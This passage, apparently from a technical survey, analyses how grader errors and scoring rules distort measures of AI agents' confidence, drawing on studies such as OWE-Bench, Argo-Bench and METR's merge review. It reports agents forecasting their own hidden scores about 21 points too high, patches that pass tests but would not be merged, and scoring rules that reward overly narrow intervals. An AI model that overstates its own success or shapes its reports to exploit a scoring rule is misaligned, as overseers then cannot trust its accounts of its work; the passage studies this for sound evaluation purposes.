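| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

If the grader errs in both directions, the estimator looks underconfident on hard tasks and overconfident on easy ones. If the grader errs only by being too strict, the estimator looks overconfident on all tasks.

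An evaluator who knows a and b can work backwards:

p = (observed rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

If the grader wrongly passes 10% of failed runs and wrongly fails 10% of successful ones, an observed success rate of 26% means a true rate of 20%. When success is rare, this correction is sensitive to small changes in the estimated error rates. Suppose the grader passes 12% of runs and still wrongly fails 10% of successful ones. The true success rate is 2.5% if it wrongly passes 10% of failed runs, but 4.9% if it wrongly passes 8%, and a small sample of human judgements is not enough to distinguish 10% from 8%.

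The effect on AUROC depends on how many of the grader's verdicts are right. Let PPV be the share of passes that are true successes and NPV the share of fails that are true failures. When AUROC compares a random pass with a random fail, there are three possibilities:

- Both verdicts are right, with probability PPV × NPV. The pass has the higher confidence with a probability equal to the true AUROC, A.
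- Both are wrong, with probability (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV). The order is reversed, so the probability is 1 − A.
- Only one is wrong. The two runs then have the same true outcome, and the probability is ½.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = ½ + (A − ½)(PPV + NPV − 1)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs truly succeed, and the grader misjudges 10% of the successes and 10% of the failures. It passes 180 successes and 80 failures, so PPV is 180/260 = 0.692. It rejects 720 failures and 20 successes, so NPV is 720/740 = 0.973. The factor PPV + NPV − 1 is therefore 0.665, and a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.665, or about 0.70. The next table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

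| True success rate | Share passed | PPV | NPV | Measured AUROC (true value 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

When success is rare, nearly all of the error in the measured AUROC comes from false accepts. At a true success rate of 5%, a grader that accepts 10% of failures but makes no other errors would lower the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.60. If the grader instead rejected 10% of successes, the AUROC would stay at almost exactly 0.80.

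Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) prove a more general version of this relation in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*. The factor depends on the grader and the success rate but not on the estimator, so given enough runs, the estimator with the highest true AUROC also has the highest measured AUROC. For the same reason, *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) concludes that one can train a model to maximise AUROC without knowing the error rates. However, the measured differences between estimators are smaller than the true ones. With a factor of 0.67, a true gap of 0.06 becomes 0.04, and an evaluator needs roughly twice as many runs to detect it.

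### How a strict grader can reverse a choice

Grader errors can distort calibration and Brier scores even when the errors are unrelated to confidence. A grader that is too strict favours whichever estimator reports lower confidence.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, observed this with short factual questions. Two models answered the questions and stated their confidence. The study compared the stated confidence with alternatives, such as rescaled versions of it, and chose whichever had the best Brier score. For this choice, it labeled the answers by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches a listed reference answer.

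Human annotators judged 115 of 141 held-out answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, mostly because of different wording or incomplete reference lists, and accepted none of the wrong ones. The chosen alternatives had a Brier score 0.239 better than the stated confidence when answers were graded by exact match, but 0.103 worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when they were graded by the human labels.

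The reversal follows from how the Brier score responds to a wrong label. If two estimators give an answer the confidences c₁ and c₂, a change in the label from y to z shifts the difference between their squared errors by

−2(c₁ − c₂)(z − y)

One correct answer in the study had a stated confidence of 1.00 and a rescaled confidence of 0.72. If the grader correctly labels it 1, the rescaled estimate is worse by 0.28² = 0.08. If the grader wrongly labels it 0, the rescaled estimate is better by 1 − 0.72² = 0.48. The error therefore shifts the comparison by 0.56, which matches the formula. If both estimators give an answer the same confidence, a grading error on it does not affect the comparison.

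The choice would have hurt a system that accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. With the chosen alternatives, the system would have accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones. But the size of the effect is uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 255 new questions, the stated confidence was better by only 0.017 under human labels, and the interval included zero.

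### Errors that depend on confidence

A grader may also be more likely to err on runs with high or low confidence. AUROC then also becomes unreliable, because the errors can raise one estimator's score relative to another's.

Suppose an estimator bases its confidence only on answer length. It gives 100 short answers a confidence of 0.8 and 100 long answers 0.4. Half of each group are correct, so its confidence is unrelated to correctness and its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader makes no errors on short answers but rejects 20 of the 50 correct long ones for having too many extra words. The passes are then 50 short and 30 long answers, and the fails are 50 short and 70 long. Of the 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs of a pass and a fail, the pass has the higher confidence in 3,500, the fail has it in 1,500, and 4,600 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the measured AUROC is (3,500 + 2,300)/9,600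 = 0.60.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found this kind of bias in common practice. They tested eight estimators with seven graders, using four models and four sets of questions. One estimator, the product of an answer's token probabilities, gives long answers low confidence, and several graders that compare an answer's words with those of a reference also penalise long answers. Length alone was a competitive estimator of confidence under those graders, but it came last under model graders, which agreed best with human annotators.

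The choice of pass mark added to the problem. Word-overlap graders score answers from 0 to 1, and earlier studies had used pass marks from 0.1 to 1.0 for similar measures. Santilli and colleagues found that agreement with people's judgments changed sharply with the pass mark, and that the best pass mark depended on the questions and on how wordy the model was. A bad pass mark could give almost every answer the same label.

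This freedom lets a researcher make a favoured method look good. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language*, did this deliberately for 14 estimators. For each estimator, they picked the grader and settings that gave it the best results, then counted how often it ranked in the top three. Thirteen of the 14 ranked there more often than when results were averaged over several model graders. The share rose from 12.5% to 50% for an estimator that uses only the least likely token in an answer, and from 31% to 56% for answer length.

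Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately for several model graders and averaging the results. With a single grader, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04, and four graders roughly halved it. Averaging reduces random variation but cannot correct errors that all the graders share. For example, one question in their data is about a Canadian-born actor who played an Irishman in a certain film. The right answer is Sutherland, but many of the listed alternatives are names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. Adding graders would not fix this, because they would all use the same faulty list.

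### From question answering to agents

All three of these studies on biased grading used question answering, where the output is usually a few words. The formulas apply equally to agents because they use only confidences and labels, but the effect sizes probably do not carry over. Exact match missed 42% of correct answers because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, whereas a program that checks whether a booking exists does not depend on phrasing.

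Hidden software tests are a closer parallel. A test written for one fix may reject a different fix that works, just as a list of reference answers rejects a paraphrase. The audit of SWE-bench Pro found many such tests, so agents' confidence in coding tasks may well look less accurate than it is.

Length bias seems likely only for some graders. A model that reads the whole transcript might be affected by the length of the run, but a check of the final database cannot be. In the household tasks that Hathidara used, successful runs were much shorter than failed ones. Length is therefore partly a valid signal in those tasks, which makes it harder to tell whether an estimator that responds to length is detecting success or sharing the grader's bias.

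A more serious risk for agents is that the estimator and the grader may be the same model or similar ones, which Santilli and colleagues warn could inflate an estimator's results. If a plausible-looking fix raises the reviewing model's confidence, as Kaddour and colleagues suspected, the same features might also lead a grading model to accept it wrongly. False accepts would then coincide with high confidence, and the reviewer would appear well calibrated. An evaluator can check for this by having people grade a sample of runs and computing a and b separately for high-confidence and low-confidence runs.

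### When the rubric and the final answer disagree

A further difficulty is that models grading with a rubric can agree with one another and still be a poor guide to success. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang et al., 2026) tested agents on 21 tasks that required drawing conclusions from raw single-cell data. In one task, an agent had to work out which immune cells react to a melanoma. A program checked whether the final answer matched exactly, and four model graders separately scored the steps of the analysis with a rubric.

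Of 1,068 runs, 125 (11.7%) gave the right final answer, but 1,066 earned some rubric credit. Runs with the right answer averaged 75.9% on the rubric, and the others averaged 58.7%. The rubric score predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.77. In the top tenth of runs by rubric score, 47 of 106 (44%) had the right answer, nearly four times the overall rate.

Random grading errors do not explain the gap. The average correlation between pairs of graders was 0.90, and their scores for the same run differed by 7.6 percentage points on average. The rubric mostly measures whether the agent carried out the important steps, and an agent can do so and still reach the wrong conclusion. In one task, agents often found the right patterns in tumour cells attached to immune cells but wrongly treated them as a cause or an effect of the contact, and none of the runs passed.

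The final check can be wrong too. Diks and colleagues acknowledge that it rejects some valid but unanticipated conclusions. They still use it as the main score and treat the rubric as a diagnostic aid.

If an evaluator skipped the final check and counted a run as correct when its rubric score was in the top tenth, PPV would be 0.44, because 47 of the 106 runs in that group had the right answer. About 8% of the remaining runs also had the right answer, so NPV would be 0.92. If these errors were unrelated to confidence, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.61. They probably are related, since an agent that has carried out every step has good reason to be confident. The measured AUROC could then be higher or lower than 0.61.

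### Graders that may abstain

A grader sometimes lacks the evidence to judge an item. If it has to answer yes or no, it will guess. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, let a model grader abstain instead. It reads the log of a run and marks each item on a checklist as yes, no or abstain, and the score leaves out the abstentions:

score = yes ÷ (yes + no)

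Suppose a slide deck has five requirements, and the grader marks three yes, one no and one abstain. The score leaves out the abstention, so it is 3/4 = 0.75. If the other four judgements are right, the true share is either 0.6 or 0.8, so an agent that predicted it exactly would still appear slightly off.

Counting abstentions as failures would give 0.6. Qin and colleagues tried this on 3,811 runs, using a version of the score that also accounts for the benchmark's official pass or fail. The gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs grew from 0.338 to 0.445. They rejected the change because a lack of evidence is not evidence of failure. The gap also grew partly because their method had already changed most items to yes in runs that officially passed, including those on which the grader had abstained, so the new rule mainly lowered the scores of failed runs.

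Most of the work that a grader cannot judge may be correct. In the question-answering study by Feng and colleagues, 79% to 89% of the answers that earlier model graders declined to judge were correct. Counting these answers as failures would have been wrong in most cases, and leaving them out would have made the models look less accurate than they were.

Graders often abstain when the log contains little evidence. On a sample of software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Qin and colleagues' grader abstained on 42.1% of items, so without further evidence the overall share of items met could lie anywhere in a range 42 percentage points wide. The study also paired successful and failed runs on the same task, and the two runs got the same score in 58 of 74 pairs.

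A grader that is allowed to abstain can still wrongly accept items. Qin and colleagues took 218 items that such a grader had marked yes and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The grader changed its verdict to no for 73.5% of them and abstained on a few more, but it still marked 21.9% yes.

People who read the same logs also had trouble telling passed runs from failed ones. On a scale of 0 to 10, they gave an average progress rating of 8.86 to runs that had officially passed and 7.88 to runs that had failed. In one failed run, the log supported all nine checklist items, but the official check rejected the saved file. Anyone who scores confidence against such a checklist should therefore also report how many items the grader decided and the lowest and highest scores that the undecided items would allow.

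### Passing tests and acceptable code

Even a test that works as intended may check less than the user wants. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often did what the task required but was not usable as it stood. METR checked by hand for missing functions, weak tests, poor documentation, formatting faults and other quality problems.

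In a later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. A maintainer decides which changes a project accepts, or "merges". The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some patches had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer models may do better.

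The opposite error, rejecting a valid patch, was rare. For 27 issues, maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one of them. People had already screened this benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, for tests that reject valid fixes.

If an agent correctly estimates that its patches have an 80% chance of passing the tests, and maintainers would merge half of those that pass, the chance of a merge is only 40%. The tests are a fair way to score a claim about passing tests, but when used to judge whether code is acceptable, they pass many patches that maintainers would reject.

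Maintainers are imperfect graders too. When METR showed them patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. This is the correction derived earlier, with a false-accept rate of 0 and a false-reject rate of 0.32. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch, and that they reject good patches by agents as often as good patches by people. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the same 34% would mean a true rate of (0.34 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.32), or about 41%.

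The maintainers were more consistent when they rated progress. They judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change, although they would have merged only 68%, so much of their disagreement with the original decisions seems to be about final details. But the agents' results did not improve much under this more lenient standard. After a similar adjustment for the human patches, the agents' success rates were still roughly half of those measured by the tests.

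## Scores with no pass mark

Some tasks have no list of requirements to complete. An agent that has to speed up a program, design a cheaper building or rebuild a machine part from a drawing can usually improve its work further, and no particular result counts as done. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such engineering tasks and scores them on continuous scales with no pass mark. An agent cannot report a probability of success on these tasks because nobody has defined success. It can predict its score, but the best number to report depends on how the evaluator measures the error.

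### The number that each rule rewards

Suppose an agent has sped up a program but has not seen the cases the evaluator will time it on. It believes its score will be 0.1 with probability 0.6, 0.3 with probability 0.2 and 0.9 with probability 0.2. The mean, or expected score, is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.3. The median is 0.1, because more than half of the probability is on that lowest score.

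Squared error rewards the mean, as it does with yes-or-no labels. For a report c and a score Y with mean m,

expected (c − Y)² = (c − m)² + variance of Y

and the agent controls only the first term, which is 0 at c = m.

Cross-entropy, a common loss for training classifiers, gives the same answer. For a label y it is

−y ln c − (1 − y) ln(1 − c)

Developers mostly use log loss with labels of 0 and 1, but the formula also accepts a fractional score y. The formula is linear in y, so the expected loss is the same expression with the mean score m in place of y. Its slope with respect to the agent's stated confidence c is (c − m)/(c(1 − c)), so the expected loss falls until c reaches m and rises afterwards.

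Under absolute error, the agent minimizes its expected error by reporting the median of the scores it expects. A small increase in c adds to the error when the score is below c and reduces it by the same amount when the score is above c, so the agent gains from raising c until the two cases are equally likely. The table shows the expected errors in the example, and the lower value in each column marks the better report.

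| Report | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (mean) | 0.096 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 (median) | 0.136 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

Absolute error is a poor choice for yes-or-no labels because it can reward overconfidence. An agent with a 0.7 chance of complete success has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if it honestly reports 0.7, but 0.30 if it reports 1. Cross-entropy has a smaller drawback. With fractional labels, it stays above 0 even when the prediction is perfect. If the agent predicts 0.5 and scores 0.5, its loss is 0.69. The evaluator can subtract this minimum loss, which depends only on the label.

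An ignorant forecaster can look better than an expert when the scoring rule doesn't match the quantity the forecasters were asked to report. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process behind the values and always gave the true mean. Another always said 0.05. The expert had a lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but a slightly higher absolute error, 0.97 to 0.96. When the expert reported the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86.

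Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either tell forecasters the scoring rule in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a scoring rule that fits that quantity. An evaluator who only asks an agent to predict its score does neither.

### Proper scoring rules

A forecast can also be a whole probability distribution, such as the agent's probabilities for its three possible scores. Under a strictly proper rule, such as the Brier score for yes-or-no events, forecasters get the best expected score only by stating their true belief. Under a rule that is only proper, other forecasts can tie with the true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea to at least 1952. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy (1956) with the first general description of such rules, for outcomes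 with finitely many possible values.

For forecasts of a single number, Gneiting uses a separate term. A rule is consistent for the mean if a forecaster can never expect to do better than by reporting the mean. Savage showed in 1971 that, apart from some technical conditions, all such rules have one form:

S(c, y) = φ(y) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(y − c)

Here φ is a convex function, meaning its curve never goes below its tangents. S is the height of the curve above its tangent at c, measured at y. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error, and φ(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) gives cross-entropy minus the part that remains even when c = y.

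A short calculation shows why the form works. If the forecaster reports c instead of the mean m, the expected score gets worse by

φ(m) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(m − c)

This is again the height of the curve above a tangent, so it cannot be negative. Absolute error does not have Savage's form, and no rescaling would make it reward reporting the mean.

### Why one number hides the spread

Readers can infer little about the range of possible results from even a correct mean. For example, the steady agent and the all-or-nothing agent should both report 0.8 for the five-requirement task.

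If each agent reports only the standard deviation of its score, no scoring rule can reward an honest answer. Gneiting explains this with a theorem due to Osband, which says that a rule can reward honest reports of a quantity only if any two distributions with the same value of that quantity also share it with every mixture of the two. The standard deviation fails this condition. An agent certain to score 0 and an agent certain to score 1 both have a standard deviation of 0, but an even mixture of the two has a standard deviation of 0.5.

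The agent can state an interval instead. An 80% interval should contain the score in 80% of runs, with 10% of scores below it and 10% above. Coverage is the share of runs whose score falls inside the interval. It is easy to check but also easy to manipulate. An agent could state an interval from 0 to 1 on four of every five runs and an interval that almost certainly misses on the fifth. These useless intervals would have about 80% coverage.

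Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which takes account of both width and coverage. For an 80% interval from l to u,

interval score = (u − l) + 10 × (distance of the score outside the interval)

Lower values are better, and the distance is 0 if the interval contains the score. The multiplier is 2 divided by the intended share of misses, here 2/0.2 = 10. With this multiplier, an agent does best on average by reporting its honest interval. Raising the upper end u by a small amount d adds d to the width and subtracts 10d from the penalty whenever the score lies above u, so it helps on average only while the chance of a higher score exceeds 0.1. The same argument applies to the lower end.

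In the example of the faster program, an interval from 0.1 to 0.9 always contains the score and gets a penalty of 0.8. An interval from 0.1 to 0.3 is narrower, but the score falls 0.6 outside it in one run of five, so its average penalty is 0.2 + 0.2 × 10 × 0.6 = 1.4.

### Scoring a whole distribution

An agent can also state its chance of reaching each possible pass mark. The evaluator then computes the squared error at each pass mark, which is the Brier score for that mark, and adds them up. Statisticians call the total the ranked probability score. Dividing it by the number of pass marks keeps it between 0 and 1.

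The table shows the expected result for two statements about the five-requirement task. The first is that the run will certainly meet four requirements. The second is that it will meet all five with probability 0.8 and otherwise none.

| Statement | Steady agent | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly four | 0 | 0.32 |
| All five with probability 0.8, otherwise none | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Each agent scores best with the statement that is true of it, although both statements have the same mean. The all-or-nothing agent cannot score below 0.16 because its results cannot be predicted before the run.

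For a continuous score, the sum becomes an integral over all possible pass marks:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the stated probability that the score will be at most x, and the second term is 1 if x is at least the actual score y and 0 otherwise. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* attributes this continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to Matheson and Winkler (1976) and notes that it is strictly proper. If the agent has to give a single number, the CRPS treats that number as certain and reduces to absolute error, so the agent should report its median.

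### An earlier proposal for long answers

Researchers began using distributions for long written answers before most of the work on agents was done. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, observed that a single confidence in a partly correct answer is ambiguous. They proposed instead giving a confidence for every level of correctness, in the form "I am x% confident that this answer is y% correct". They also treated correctness as a distribution, because evaluators can disagree about the quality of a long answer.

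The confidences came from two methods. In the first, a model rated its own answer several times, and the confidence in each level was the share of ratings at that level. In the second, the model answered the same question again several times, and the confidence in each level was the share of new answers with that level of similarity to the original answer. The overall calibration error was the average of the errors at each level, weighted by how often the level occurred.

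Neither method was best on every task. Averaged over five models, the error on factual questions from the ASQA dataset was 18.3% with similarity and 29.0% with self-rating. On summaries of news articles, it was 64.5% with similarity and 15.2% with self-rating.

The measure treats the levels as unrelated categories. If an answer is fully correct, putting all the confidence on "80% correct" counts as no better than putting it on "0% correct". Huang and colleagues acknowledged this and also reported the correlation between expected confidence and expected correctness. The ranked probability score directly accounts for the order of the levels. With levels in steps of 0.2, the penalty would be 0.2 for "80% correct" and 1 for "0% correct".

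Another difficulty is that repeated self-ratings measure how much a model's ratings vary, not how unsure it should be. A model that always rates its answers four out of five would count as certain, no matter how often the grader disagreed.

### Forecasting hidden engineering scores

Cole and colleagues collected medians and intervals from agents on 26 tasks in software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing. Agents had 4 to 18 hours for each task. Each of 14 models attempted every task eight times, for 2,912 runs in total. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6%. On this scale, 0% is the baseline, usually the result of the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of what is attainable.

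In each task, the agent works with some provided cases, and the evaluator scores the result on hidden ones. For instance, an agent might write a program that rebuilds example parts from drawings, and the evaluator then tests the program on drawings the agent has never seen. After each run, the same model read the task instructions and the run's log. It then forecast the hidden score as a median and an 80% interval, and forecast the score on the provided cases. The prompt described the difference between the two sets of cases, and the model had to name the main risk, which should have encouraged caution.

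The forecasts were 21 points too high on average (95% interval 18 to 25). All 14 models overestimated, by between 13 points (Beam 1.0) and 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). The 80% intervals contained the hidden score in only 55% of runs. The score fell below the interval in 44% of runs and almost never above it. These figures cover 21 tasks because the other five had no usable score on the provided cases.

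Part of the 21 points could come from comparing median forecasts with mean scores. In one of every seven software runs, the work passed every check on the provided cases but scored 0 on the hidden ones. Suppose an agent knows that it has a 15% chance of scoring 0 and will otherwise score 60. It would correctly forecast a median of 60, but its mean score would be 51, so its forecasts would be 9 points too high on average. This cannot explain the errors in the intervals, however, because 44% of scores fell below the agents' 80% intervals, and only about 10% would have if the intervals had been accurate.

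Most of the error came from expecting the work to carry over to new cases. Scores on the provided cases were 18 points higher than hidden scores, but the agents expected a gap of only 5.5 points. Those two figures account for roughly 12 of the 21 points, and the remaining 9 came from overestimating the score on the provided cases. The size of the gap depended on how the two sets of cases differed:

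| Provided cases | Actual gap (points) | Share of the gap that agents expected |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the hidden cases | 10.6 | About 20% |
| Supplied with their answers | 20.9 | 55% |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 23.8 | 27% |

Before reading any forecasts, Cole and colleagues set a test for their claim that agents cannot tell whether their work will hold up. The claim would pass if agents expected less than half of the gap in the last two groups, where the gap was largest. The agents' forecasts met this condition in the last group and narrowly missed it in the second.

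The errors were largest in two tasks that required a model to work on new machines or in new regions. The agents forecast hidden scores of 75 to 82, but the actual averages were 24 to 33. They had expected a loss of only 15 to 18 points. In about half of all runs across all tasks, the agent named a risk that the work would not generalise, but the forecasts in those runs were just as far off as in the rest.

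The forecasts were still useful for choosing between attempts. For each model and task, Cole and colleagues compared a random attempt with the best of the eight in hindsight. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast recovered 41% of the difference, and picking the one with the highest score on the provided cases recovered 50%. An error that raises all eight forecasts equally does not change which attempt has the highest forecast.

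Two features of the study make it harder to generalise the 21-point figure to other agents. Reviewers rejected tasks on which a frontier agent did too well in trials, which favours tasks where agents do worse than they might expect. The models also made their forecasts from a log after the run, not while they were working. But forecasting afterwards probably didn't cause the overconfidence, since 89% of runs already contained the agent's own estimate of its score, and those estimates were 25 points too high.

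### What a score of 0.5 means

Speeds, costs and geometric errors have different units, so a benchmark has to convert them to a common scale. OWE-Bench does this with three fixed points. The floor is the reward for missing, invalid or rule-breaking work. The baseline b is usually the reward for the unchanged starting solution, and the ceiling c is an estimate of the best attainable result. A run with reward r gets the score

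(r − b) ÷ (c − b)

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. With a baseline of 0.2 and a ceiling of 1, a reward of 0.6 becomes 0.5.

The ceilings rest on different kinds of evidence. Six are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle in a set. Six are estimated engineering limits, four add a margin to the best known result, eight come from a model or reference solution, and two are targets chosen by the task's author. On the concrete-building task, the ceiling is a design 0.37% cheaper than the best known one. Cole and colleagues caution that agents may be unable to reach some ceilings and may exceed others.

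The path to the ceiling differs as well. On several speed tasks, the reward is

r = ln(1 ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ ln 20

where p is the share of the distance from the starting speed to an estimated limit that the agent has covered. A reward of 0.5 requires p = 0.78, and a reward of 1 requires p = 0.95. On the chess task, by contrast, 0.5 is simply halfway between the starting model's reward and the reward for solving everything. A forecast of 0.5 therefore makes a different claim about the work on each task, even if it is equally accurate on both.

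The conversion also affects which forecasts an evaluator can translate from one scale to the other. Suppose an agent is equally likely to cover 50% or 95% of the distance on a speed task. The rewards are 0.23 and 1, so its expected reward is 0.62. Converting its expected progress of 72.5% would give only 0.43, so a forecaster who is asked for a mean needs to know the final scale. An evaluator can convert medians and the ends of intervals directly if the conversion preserves the order of results, because each result keeps its rank.

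Moving a ceiling changes the apparent size of every error. If each ceiling had been twice as far above its baseline, a forecast that was 20 points too high would have been only 10 points too high. Its squared error would have been a quarter as large, although the agent's judgement would have been no better.

### When the reference sets the scale

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) provides a measured example of this effect. It tested 14 models on 210 tasks at a simulated food delivery company. In 72 of the tasks, the agent has to forecast a business figure, such as next month's courier pay, with a point estimate and an 80% interval. These forecasts are the agent's work, not estimates of its own success, but they raise the same scoring problem.

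The grader compares each forecast with a reference forecast, which has a point r and a standard deviation s. It first converts every dollar amount v to asinh((v − r)/s). Close to r, this measures distance in units of s, and further away it grows more slowly, like a logarithm. The grader then combines the absolute error of the agent's point m with its interval score:

WIS = (½ × |y − m| + 0.1 × interval score) ÷ 1.5

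grade = 100 × (1 − WIS ÷ 0.623)

The constant 0.623 is the median weighted interval score (WIS) of the reference forecasts across the benchmark, so a forecast with that score gets a grade of 0. A perfect forecast gets 100, and the lowest possible grade is −200.

In one task, agents forecast the base pay of couriers for June. The usual reference repeats the last visible month and has a standard deviation of $13.2 million. The mean grade of 47 forecasts against this reference was 84.7. Tomitsuka and colleagues then graded the same forecasts against the finance department's plan, which is the reference in a harder version of the task and has a standard deviation of $1.0 million. The mean grade fell to 6.0, although the forecasts' median error was only 1.57%.

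To see where the difference comes from, suppose the actual figure equals the reference point and an agent's forecast is $1 million too high, with an interval of zero width. The forecast's WIS is asinh(1/13.2) = 0.08 under the first reference, for a grade of 88, and asinh(1) = 0.88 under the second, for a grade of −41.

A narrow reference can be reasonable if the company already has an accurate plan and wants to know whether the agent improves on it. But the grade then measures improvement over the plan, so a low grade doesn't mean the forecast was bad. When agents attempted the harder version itself, 46 of their 47 intervals contained the true figure, yet the mean grade was only 4.8 because the median interval was nearly three times as wide as the plan's.

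Scoring against a reference can also undermine the incentive to be honest. Forecasters often use a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecast's error divided by the reference's error. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Raising negative values to 0 makes this worse by removing the penalty for a reckless forecast. Suppose an honest forecast would get a skill of −0.2, which becomes 0. An overly narrow interval has a 10% chance of a skill of 0.5 and is otherwise far worse than the reference, which also becomes 0. Its expected score is 0.05, so it is the better choice.

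To check how often this would matter in their data, Tomitsuka and colleagues treated each forecast as the agent's true belief and searched for a different statement with a better expected grade. Under a skill score cut off at 0, the honest statement was best for 18.6% of forecasts, and a narrower interval had a better expected grade for 71.9%. Under their own grade, the honest statement was best for 96.7%, and the exceptions were due to the limit of −200.

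The agents' intervals were too narrow even without that incentive. Across 4,553 forecasts, their 80% intervals contained the true figure 44.8% of the time. Some of the figures were hard to predict, since even the reference that repeats the last month had only 66% coverage outside December, but the agents' coverage of those same figures was 44.7%. Coverage, unlike the grade, does not depend on the choice of reference, so Tomitsuka and colleagues report it and the absolute error alongside the grade.

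## How the label changes calibration and Brier scores

If an evaluator stores a confidence estimate and a completion score for every run, they can calculate ECE and the Brier score under several labels without rerunning the agent. The results often differ from label to label, sometimes enough to change which of two estimators looks better, and most of the difference can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

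### Calibration error with fractional labels

With fractional labels, ECE compares confidence in each group of runs with the group's mean score instead of its success rate. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ECE this way for tasks with partial credit, treating the confidence number as a predicted degree of success.

Suppose three runs each have a confidence of 0.7, and their completion scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The mean score is 0.8, so the confidence is too low by 0.1. If only complete success counts, the labels are 1, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.33, and the same confidence is too high by 0.37.

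Chance also affects ECE differently under pass-or-fail labels and completion scores. If a perfectly calibrated estimator has 25 runs in a group with a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.25/25) = 0.1, so the group shows an average gap of about 0.08 by chance alone. If the label is instead a completion score with a standard deviation of 0.2 within the group, the standard error is 0.04 and the average gap is about 0.03. With few runs, some of the extra ECE under a pass-or-fail label may therefore be noise.

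### The gap between the two averages

ECE can never be smaller than the distance between the mean confidence and the mean label over all runs. Let w be a group's share of the runs, c̄ its mean confidence and ȳ its mean label. Then

ECE = Σ w × |c̄ − ȳ| ≥ |Σ w × (c̄ − ȳ)| = |mean confidence − mean label|

ECE is at least the absolute difference between mean confidence and the success rate, because overestimates in some groups of runs offset underestimates in others when that difference is computed, while both add to ECE. The two quantities are equal if the estimator is too high in every group or too low in every group. The bound needs only the two averages, so it is the same however the evaluator groups the runs. In GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of software fixes, mean confidence was 73% and the success rate was 35%, which gives a bound of 0.38, not far below the measured ECE of 0.42.

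The browser tasks of Gill and colleagues show how much the mean label can change. They did not collect confidence estimates, so we calculate ECE for an imaginary estimator that reports 0.5 on every run. All its runs fall in one group, so the bound is exact and its ECE equals the gap between 0.5 and the mean label. The table uses their mean scores for Comet and for GPT-5.5 with text and screenshots.

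| Label | Comet, mean label | ECE of a constant 0.5 | GPT-5.5, mean label | ECE of a constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete success | 0.027 | 0.473 (too high) | 0 | 0.500 (too high) |
| Successful checkpoints | 0.354 | 0.146 (too high) | 0.218 | 0.282 (too high) |
| Step fraction | 0.647 | 0.147 (too low) | 0.467 | 0.033 (too high) |
| Checkpoint fraction | 0.700 | 0.200 (too low) | 0.495 | 0.005 (too high) |

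For Comet, the constant 0.5 estimate is overconfident under two labels and underconfident under the other two. For GPT-5.5, it is almost perfectly calibrated against the checkpoint fraction, but its ECE against complete success is 0.5, the highest a constant 0.5 can have. Any other estimator whose confidence averages 0.5 on Comet's runs would also have an ECE of at least 0.47 under complete success, however well it distinguished good runs from bad ones.

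No estimator can escape this by choosing its average cleverly. The mean confidence is a single number, and its distances from two mean labels add up to at least the distance between them:

ECE under label 1 + ECE under label 2 ≥ |mean of label 1 − mean of label 2|

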